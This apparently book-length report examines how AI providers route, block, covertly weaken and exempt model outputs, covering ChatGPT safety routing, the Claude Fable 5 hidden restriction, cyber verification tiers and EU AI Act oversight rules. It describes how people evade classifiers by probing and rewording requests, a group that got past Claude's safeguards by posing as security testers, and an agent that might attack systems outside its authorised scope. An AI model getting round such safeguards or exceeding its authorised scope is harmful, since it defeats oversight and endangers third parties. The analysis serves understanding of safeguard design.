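| Weakened answer | A less useful answer from the model she chose | Nothing, even if she checks which model replied |

A visible fallback is usually the most convenient of these for her, because she still gets an answer and knows to treat it with more care. A weakened answer doesn't look restricted, so she has no reason to contest it or try another model. She may spend a week following bad advice and then blame the chips for the poor results.

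### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety routing system in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch to a model that OpenAI considered better suited to them. It chose the model separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

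Turley was responding to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model that some people had become attached to. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not tell users when it switched models. It also described a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to the stricter model. Questions about the model's own persona or awareness also triggered a switch. OpenAI had earlier presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower purpose.

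Naming the model on request is a poor form of notice, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask. The system also routes the question separately, as a new message, so someone who asks "Which model wrote that?" might get the name of the model handling the question instead of the one that wrote the earlier reply. If Lex's findings are right, asking about the model could itself cause a switch.

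OpenAI might have had a good reason to be discreet, since a person in distress could take a prominent safety notice as an accusation and stop talking. But a small label showing which model wrote each reply would carry little of that risk.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the late notices

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2.

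The rerouting began before most users could see it. Only the newest test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a message at first, and OpenAI promised to add messages to its other programs within days. Customers who used the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, could check their logs to see which model had responded.

OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect very little traffic, but acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Some checks also applied to a whole account instead of a single request. A developer who tested a company's defences on Monday could therefore have had a request about an ordinary web page rerouted to GPT-5.2 on Tuesday, with no message on either day. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

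Once the model was available, OpenAI had a safety reason not to delay the rerouting. But it could have delayed the release for a few days, until every program could display the notice.

### Fable 5's hidden restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but with more safeguards. In the Claude apps, requests about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry visibly fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8. So did attempts at distillation, which means using one model's output to train another.

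Anthropic treated one further topic differently. The restriction covered frontier LLM development, meaning work on the most advanced large language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic disclosed it in the model's system card, a 319-page document about safety tests. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quotes the original passage, which stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by methods such as:

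- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives
- steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of the model's weights, or a few extra ones, without retraining the rest

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the same passage, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said it expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended effect.

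The average makes the restriction look milder than it was for the organisations it affected. If, for example, they sent 1% of all traffic and received every weakened answer, about 3% of their requests would have received one.

Anthropic's main stated concern was that Fable 5 might speed up the work of other developers who lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that technical enforcement would stop those most willing to break the terms.

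The weakening was also hard to confine to its target. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of it caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The launched version did not increase apparent distress. Anthropic reported the prototypes' effects as a question of the model's welfare, but they also suggest that trying to limit one ability can disrupt others.

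The technical instructions gave developers little chance of noticing the restriction. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), published on launch day, explained how software could detect a refusal and listed three categories: cybersecurity, biology and extraction of the model's reasoning. Even developers who followed this guide would have missed the weakened answers about frontier LLM development.

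### The objections and the reversal

Researchers began to object within hours. Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared the policy would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

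Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they frustrated users, but he considered the hidden restriction damaging.

Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic was keeping the best model for its own frontier research while denying it to others, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. If a company really wanted to slow AI development, he wrote, it should stop using its own top model for frontier work and let everyone else use it. Then, "by definition", the frontier would not advance. That would be true only until someone else used the model to build a better one. His objection about the concentration of power is stronger, and making the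 restriction visible doesn't address it.

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic reversed its decision to keep the restriction secret. It apologised and told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The restriction itself remained, although Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that he wanted Anthropic to drop it entirely.

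The company also cited national security. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the safeguards would prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. The article describes the original measure as a switch to a less capable model, but the original system card ruled this out.

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with American export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026), so few people can have used the visible version in June.

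### The argument for a hidden safeguard

Anthropic explained why it had originally chosen secrecy. Its argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A visible block shows people which requests trigger the classifier.
2. Someone who wants to evade the classifier can reword a request until it gets through.
3. A visible safeguard must therefore withstand repeated probing, which takes time to achieve.
4. A hidden safeguard gives evaders no such signal, so the provider can target it more narrowly.
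5. Hiding the safeguard therefore lets the provider release the model sooner and with fewer false positives.

The first two steps of the argument are convincing. Mowshowitz compares a visible block to an oracle that evaders can use to check whether they have succeeded. He adds that a provider has to compensate by blocking a much wider range of requests, including many harmless ones.

Some evidence supports this wider range. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, so the visible safeguards may have affected up to 5% of sessions, compared with 0.03% of traffic for the hidden safeguard. The comparison is rough because a session can contain many requests and the safeguards covered different topics. Anthropic also warned after the reversal that users might see more false positives.

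The fourth step is weaker, because evaders can measure the quality of the answers. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves a certain type of chip-design problem 60% of the time, but only 40% when the safeguard is active. An evader who tries two wordings about 100 times each would have a good chance of detecting the difference. This is slower than reading a notice, but 200 requests would cost little for a laboratory that can afford to train a frontier model.

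A PhD student who asks her question only once can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the limits of the model, a flaw in her code or a hidden safeguard. Secrecy can therefore mislead honest users more than the well-funded evaders it was meant to stop.

It can also spoil research results. If the student rejects a good training method because Fable 5 implemented it badly, her conclusion is wrong and she could not tell why from her records. Someone who compares several models on the same work would underrate Fable 5, and readers of the comparison would repeat the error.

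A visible fallback lets testers account for how safeguards affect a model's score. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In 20.9% of the trials, Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task after a safety refusal. Fable 5 scored 84.3% overall, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. A tester who knows about the fallbacks can attribute much of the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the safeguards, whereas a hidden restriction would make the same gap look like a lack of ability.

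Mowshowitz mainly objects that secrecy makes unaffected people suspicious. He would rather have a visible fallback in 0.3% of cases, ten times Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% for the hidden version, than have a large share of organisations wonder whether every odd answer was deliberate. His figures are illustrative, but many users claimed that the true rate must be higher than Anthropic's estimate. They couldn't check, so even an accurate estimate would not have reassured them.

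He also points out that every AI company trains its models to avoid some outputs, usually without telling the user each time. The comparison is only partly fair. Ordinary training affects everyone who uses the model, so outsiders can test for it, but when a safeguard switches on for certain requests, testers can't be sure they measured the same model other people get.

The fifth step omits another way to release a model quickly, which is to start with a broad visible safeguard and narrow it later. Anthropic did this for biology. By September 2026, based on its own measurements, it also listed frontier LLM development among the categories with few false positives. If those measurements are accurate, Anthropic took about three months to make the visible version of that safeguard reasonably precise.

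A provider could also delay the notice, for example by telling users a week later which answers it had weakened. This would slow evaders and let researchers discard the affected results. The student would still lose a week, so a delayed notice is better than permanent secrecy but worse than an immediate notice.

### What people see in the Claude apps now

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 falls back to another model, the app currently displays a notice of the switch and labels the response with the name of the model that answered. Biology requests fall back to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same fallback models for that model in most Claude apps.

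The model menu then stays on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation. One wrong block can therefore lower the quality of every later answer, even on unrelated topics. Users can switch back at any time, but the flagged text is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

Users can also turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses when a request is blocked, and the user can edit the request or send it to a less capable model. This suits someone comparing models, who would rather have no answer than one from the wrong model. Most other people will probably prefer the default.

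Anthropic now applies a similar classifier for frontier LLM development to Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 5. On both Opus models, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, with no fallback.

### What developers see in the API

Developers who build their own products on Claude have to arrange fallbacks themselves. If they don't, the API returns a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it.

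The response usually includes a short explanation and one of five categories. Anthropic added the one for frontier LLM development after the launch-day guide.

| Category | What it covers | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Work that could enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| `bio` | Work that could enable biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Development of competing AI models | Yes |
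| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

If the developer has set up a fallback, the response names the model that answered. A marker shows where one model took over from another and which category caused the switch. A usage record lists every model that tried to answer.

At launch, Anthropic charged nothing for a refusal that came before any output. It now charges for such refusals in three categories, as another way to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

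The charge is probably too small to deter someone seriously trying to evade the restrictions. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens, which are fragments of text. The refusal in Anthropic's example used 412 tokens, so 10,000 probes of that length would cost about $41. A developer with 200,000 tokens in a coding session could pay $2 for a single wrong refusal, before any discount for stored text. An honest user can therefore pay several hundred times as much per refusal as someone testing short prompts.

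### What the notices leave out

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed or saw may trigger a block. The category identifies the topic but not the passage that triggered the block. If the notice named the file or web page responsible, the user could remove it and try again, but someone trying to evade the classifiers could use the same information.

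Some refusals come with no category or explanation, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent. Anthropic also doesn't publish the default routes for each model in the API, so developers can learn which model handles a refused request only from the response.

The marker for a fallback can also disappear after the first switch. For about an hour, the API may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. The responses have no marker, because no model refused the messages. If a developer displays a notice only when the marker appears, users won't know that the less capable model is still answering. The software should check the model's name and the usage record for every response.

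People who use Claude through another company's product depend on that company to tell them about the switch. Anthropic can give the developer a complete record of it, but a patient using a health app built on Claude may see only the answer.

### How to contest a block

In the Claude apps, people can report a wrong block with the "Send feedback" button. Anthropic uses these reports to improve its classifiers. It also runs verification programmes for people whose legitimate work in cybersecurity or biology keeps triggering the classifiers.

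OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra check may delay an answer or prevent ChatGPT from showing it. A notice about the check doesn't by itself mean that the user has broken a rule.

Users can mark a response with a thumbs-down. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a harmless request, users can send its support staff the exact message, the model, the time, the request number and a brief description of the task. These details would help an employee find the block in the company's records.

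Neither company promises a decision or a deadline in its instructions. The feedback button may help future users, but it is not an appeal in the usual sense, because nobody commits to reconsidering the request. The hospital alert in Strom's trial at least directed doctors to a pharmacist who could release the order. In practice, most users of an AI model can only reword the request or accept the weaker model.

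### Published rules and their change records

AI companies also publish general rules for their models and customers. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI publishes dated versions so readers can compare them. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. In January 2026, the company replaced an earlier, shorter list of principles with a new text. Usage policies set out what customers may do. Anthropic announced a revision of its usage policy in August 2025, a month before the changes took effect.

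These records would not have revealed the restrictions described here. Turley presented ChatGPT's routing as a way to deliver answers that followed the existing Model Spec. Anthropic presented the hidden safeguard as enforcement of terms customers had already accepted. In both cases, users could have read every published rule without learning that the company had changed how it applied them.

The Fable 5 system card's list of changes records, under 11 June, that Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. It identifies the revised sections and even the removal of the word "further" from one sentence. This is more thorough than many corporate change records, but the item comes last for that day, below notes about American spelling and formatting.

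Anthropic also removed the original passage from the card. The new text describes the earlier safeguard only as a "runtime modification" of Claude's capabilities, so readers have to look elsewhere, such as in Willison's quotation, for the three methods or the 0.03% estimate. Keeping the old passage in an appendix would have made the record complete.

### The revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards

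Anthropic explained a later change much more fully in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026. The company said it had made the biology classifier less strict. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

Anthropic told users in the announcement that Fable 5 would now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology, and give clinicians more help. The model would still fall back to Opus 5 for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic didn't consider Fable 5 suitable for professional biology research or drug development.

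Anthropic said it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Beneficial and dangerous biology can also look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The classifier has its own "constitution", separate from Claude's, which describes what to allow and block. Anthropic rewrote it to block fewer harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

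This is a good explanation for ordinary users but gives outside experts little to check. Anthropic didn't publish the rewritten rules in the announcement, or say how many dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after the change. Without those numbers, readers can't tell from the 85% figure whether the new boundary is better.

The date of the change also depended on which service people used. According to Anthropic's help page, the new classifier took effect on 6 August in the Claude apps and on Anthropic's own developer platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Two researchers using different services could send the same biology question to Fable 5 on the same day and get answers from different models. Because the model's name stayed the same, anyone publishing results from that period would need to record the date, the service and the model that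 answered.

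## Lifting an AI model's safeguards for verified users

Professional computer security testers often need help that an AI model's cybersecurity classifiers block. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran programmes that let these testers verify their identity and have some of the blocks removed. The programmes granted an exemption, like the one DJI offered to verified public safety agencies.

### Why a better classifier would not be enough

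An online shop might hire a penetration tester to break in and report its weaknesses. The tester could ask a model for code that exploits a flaw in the shop's checkout, and a thief could send an identical request. A classifier can't distinguish the two requests if it has no access to the tester's contract. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or an attack.

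Users can lie when they state their purpose. RSA, a security company, quotes Anthropic's account of a state-sponsored group that used Claude against about thirty targets and broke into a few of them. The group bypassed Claude's safeguards by "pretending to work for legitimate security-testing organizations".

A provider that wants to help the tester but not the thief therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a passport, a company registration or a professional certificate. This evidence can establish who the applicant is, but not how they will use the model.

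### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides blocked work into prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "dual use" work with legitimate defensive purposes. Approval lifted only the blocks on dual-use work. One approval email from 2 September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited the exemption to one organisation and the uses described in its application.

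A separate scheme, Project Glasswing, had given selected organisations access to the more capable Mythos models since April. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two into a programme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
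| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last rule will catch only criminals who reveal their intent. The exemption doesn't affect safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

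Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company needs its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs proof of its competence, and its staff must have had background checks. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government, and applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

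The user limits make sense because each extra user adds another account that someone could steal. If, for illustration, each account had a one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, a team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of losing at least one, compared with about 2.5% for a team of 25.

Stolen access keys are a similar danger. An API key is a string of characters that lets software use an account, so anyone who copies the key also gets the exemption. Defense Access currently allows keys that expire within seven days, but from 15 December 2026 it will allow none. The two upper tiers already require administrators to turn keys off in Anthropic's developer console. Anthropic recommends a system that issues short-lived credentials instead.

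Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### What the exemption changes

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with the safeguards for different tiers on a benchmark of 10 cyber operations, each with several stages. It tried each operation five times per tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

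| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. The Red Team result was 68%, so the remaining safeguards did not measurably lower the model's success rate for those users on this test.

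The result for Defense Access is harder to interpret. Multi-stage attacks mostly fall outside that tier, so Anthropic presumably wanted a high number of blocks. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often the same safeguards wrongly block someone analysing malware, which is what a Defense user most needs to know.

For Red Team users, protection against misuse depends largely on whether Anthropic approved the right people and notices when one of them does something wrong. Some real-time blocks remain, for example on deploying ransomware.

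### One firm from application to test

In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer has hired a penetration-testing firm with eight employees to attack its online shop before the Christmas sales, and the firm wants to use Claude.

The firm has a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so it first has to open a developer or Enterprise account. It has no industry accreditation, but Anthropic accepts other evidence from smaller firms:

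- business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm must also attest to security controls, including company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and phishing-resistant login. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application.

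By default, the Red Team Access exemption covers only work on the firm's own systems, so it doesn't cover the retailer's shop. Work for customers needs a second approval as a "managed service", which takes about a week. Under this arrangement, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the retailer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Using the exemption for customers without this approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

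The firm's administrator then creates a separate workspace, adds the testers and turns on the exemption there. Every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit of 75 users, even one who never runs a test. An eight-person firm won't reach the limit, but a larger one should keep count, because going even one user over removes the exemption from all its workspaces.

Finally, the retailer has to give permission for the test itself. Its contract with the firm lists the servers the testers may attack and the dates on which they may do so. The complete set of authorisations looks like this:

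| Authorisation | Who gives it | What it covers | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the firm | Anthropic | The firm's tier and its service for customers | Claude blocks the work, or the firm breaks the programme's terms |
| Assignment of access | The firm's administrator | Particular users in a workspace | Claude blocks the tester's requests |
| Permission for the test | The retailer | Particular systems, dates and methods | Claude may help anyway, and the tester may be breaking the law |

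The rescue crew in the first example similarly needed both legal authorisation and a drone whose software allowed the flight. The missing permission is more dangerous here because the software may not stop the work.

Suppose the shop's checkout sends customers to a payment company's server. The retailer can't authorise an attack on that server, but an AI agent might follow the link and start looking for weaknesses. Anthropic has approved the firm and the administrator has assigned the tester, so neither check will stop the agent, even though the payment company, which bears the risk, hasn't consented.

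The firm should therefore enforce the contract with its own constraints, such as network rules that let the agent reach only the listed servers. For OpenAI's models, *Cybersecurity checks* similarly recommends comparing each proposed action with the approved scope, pausing unclear ones for a human decision, keeping audit logs and refusing to act when no review is available. The page also explains that trusted access doesn't set the scope of a test.

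Training may also help. On 5 November, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model it had trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Network rules are still the better protection because they work even if the model gets the scope wrong.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team. At the time, OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join.

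The programme soon became more complex. In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of cybersecurity products with three levels of model access, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. On 10 August, it introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and advanced research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
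| Access for individuals | Defense tier only | Blue only |
| Turning on the exemption | An administrator assigns it on most business products | An administrator enables it, and users also switch it on in the Codex app |
| Account security | Multi-factor login, with short-lived keys or none | A physical security key for individual members |
| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service | Internal use only, with a separate programme for partners |
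| Data retention | Required, with some exceptions | Customers need separate approval to avoid it |

The switch in OpenAI's Codex app is off by default, so an approved tester can keep the normal safeguards for ordinary programming and lift them only for security work. This makes the exemption work more like an override. Anthropic's Team plan instead applies the exemption automatically to every user in the organisation.

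OpenAI's rule on customers is less clear than Anthropic's. OpenAI allows members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but also limits Daybreak to "approved internal use". The invented firm could reasonably read this as permission to test the shop as long as the retailer never uses the model. It could also conclude that it must join the partner programme first, so it should ask OpenAI before signing the contract.

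Daybreak Blue helps less with offensive work than its name might suggest. When OpenAI launched the tiers, it measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports these rates:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
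| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the external checks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model had also learned to refuse such requests itself, so OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that. OpenAI designed and ran this evaluation, and a model can complete a request without answering it correctly.

Blue currently reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but reducing them on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol requires Red. A Blue member therefore has to choose between the newer model and the one with fewer restrictions. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red.

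### Wrong decisions and small teams

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often refused requests from many defenders. A defender whose request is wrongly refused may lose hours during an attack, while the attacker may be using a model with no such safeguards.

Anthropic has written that it expects to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Under the earlier version of the programme, approved users could also ask staff to review a block they thought was wrong.

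OpenAI offers less help with a failed identity check, saying its support staff can't change the result or explain the checks behind it. It has also admitted a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologised and asked those members to apply again, but didn't guarantee approval.

If a customer's software doesn't give each user a separate identifier and OpenAI detects suspicious activity, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation, including people who did nothing wrong. Customers can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

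The paperwork burdens small teams more because it is much the same for eight employees as for 800. A skilled tester working alone can't apply for either company's offensive tier, and a firm founded six months ago would need one of the stronger proofs that Anthropic accepts, such as an accreditation. These rules exclude some competent people, but they make it harder for a criminal to register a company and apply the same week.

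Both companies also let small organisations receive the results without using the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a user can steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a suggested repair has much less opportunity to do so.

OpenAI's partners provide a similar service. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) lists 16 of them, including Accenture, IBM and Cisco. Their service suits the furniture retailer, which only wants a safer shop, but not the eight-person testing firm, which would have to compete with them.

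### Who decides whom to trust

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A rejected firm may lose customers to an approved one even if its testers are just as good.

Anthropic says it wants to spread these abilities as widely as it responsibly can. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, listed reasons for refusing applicants, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is too vague for a small firm to know whether it qualifies.

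Only the provider can switch off a model's safeguards, but it doesn't have to be the only judge of which users qualify for an exception. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from outside bodies such as CREST as evidence of competence. An outside body could also hear appeals, which would matter most to firms that compete with a provider's own partners.

### Logs that customers may not want

A penetration test produces a list of ways to break into the customer's systems. If the testing firm uses Claude, some of that information will be in the conversations that Anthropic retains to monitor for misuse. Anthropic's default terms also require human review of automated safety flags, so its staff may read parts of the test. The customer might reasonably object to another company holding this material.

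Organisations already exempt from data retention for certain Claude models can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control. Neither option clearly helps a small firm that works for customers, so the firm should tell the retailer about the retention before the test begins.

The case for keeping records is strong because the exemption removes most of the blocks. Without records, Anthropic would be unlikely to discover that a tester had attacked the payment company. But retention doesn't have to be compulsory for everyone. OpenAI, for example, can separately approve customers for zero retention, and it then adds checks on individual requests.

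### What the companies have published

Anthropic has published figures on the benefits. Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have been rated critical or high in severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, so the true total is probably higher. But the partners were hand-picked, so their results are weak evidence of what thousands of self-selected applicants will do.

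Few membership figures are available. Glasswing began with about 50 participants and added 150 organisations in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). AlgeriaTech repeats another outlet's report that OpenAI's programme had reached thousands of verified defenders and hundreds of teams by May.

Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejected, how often it still wrongly blocked approved users, how many exemptions it withdrew or how many members misused their access. OpenAI also hasn't said how many accounts its verification error affected. Both companies should have most of these numbers, since they process the applications and monitor the accounts. Even yearly totals would help outsiders judge whether the checks are too strict or too loose.

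## European law on overrides, logs and notice of changes

AI companies largely decide for themselves who can lift a safeguard, what to log and when to announce a change. Three European Union laws partly restrict these choices. The AI Act requires human oversight and logs for certain AI systems, the Machinery Regulation restricts changes to a machine's safety settings, and the Digital Content Directive lets consumers cancel a digital service that has changed for the worse.

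### Rejecting an AI system's output

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). A system counts as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. General chatbots and coding agents are not high-risk in ordinary use, so Article 14 doesn't apply to most of the restrictions in Claude and ChatGPT.

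The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, assigns people to oversee it. The provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
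- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The last four follow the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces. Suppose an AI system ranks 200 job applicants and puts a good candidate in 180th place. The recruiter can ignore the ranking and invite the candidate to an interview, or stop using the system.

The Act's duty on automation bias is weak because the Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers catch mistakes. Most of the Claude Code testers approved a dangerous command, so reminding overseers to stay alert is unlikely to be enough. Planting a few known errors, as Anthropic did, would test overseers better.

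The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it. These people confirm a match that the machine has proposed, whereas Arkin's two keys release a shot that the machine has blocked. According to the text on DATUREX, the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. That exception could remove the second check where a false match does the most harm, for example when it leads to an arrest.

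### Whether the Act covers lifting a constraint

The AI Act has no specific rule about a person who lifts a safety constraint. Whether Article 14 applies depends on where the constraint comes from.

If a high-risk AI system itself produces the block, the block is one of its outputs, and Article 14 expressly mentions disregarding an output. When a hospital uses such a system to warn about dangerous prescriptions, a doctor who overrides a warning is disregarding an output, and the prescription goes ahead. The power to disregard an output therefore works as a release override in this case. A near-absolute block like the one in Strom's trial might be hard to reconcile with Article 14, although the words "appropriate and proportionate" give the hospital's supplier some discretion.

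If the constraint is a separate rule that limits the AI system, such as a maximum speed, lifting it lets the system do more rather than rejecting any of its output. Article 14 gives no one a right to lift such a constraint, and its stated aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights counts against inferring that right.

Other articles restrict such a release indirectly. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so they breach the Act if they lift a constraint contrary to those instructions. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the provider's legal duties. But the Act does not specify who should approve a release, what reason they must give or how long the release may last.

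### Logs and instructions under the AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Chevron also keeps its bypass records for at least six months.

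Article 12 lists what each log entry must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. These logs are close to override logs, but they don't have to include the verifiers' reasons. They also identify the people who accept a match the system proposes, though an investigator might learn more from those who reject one.

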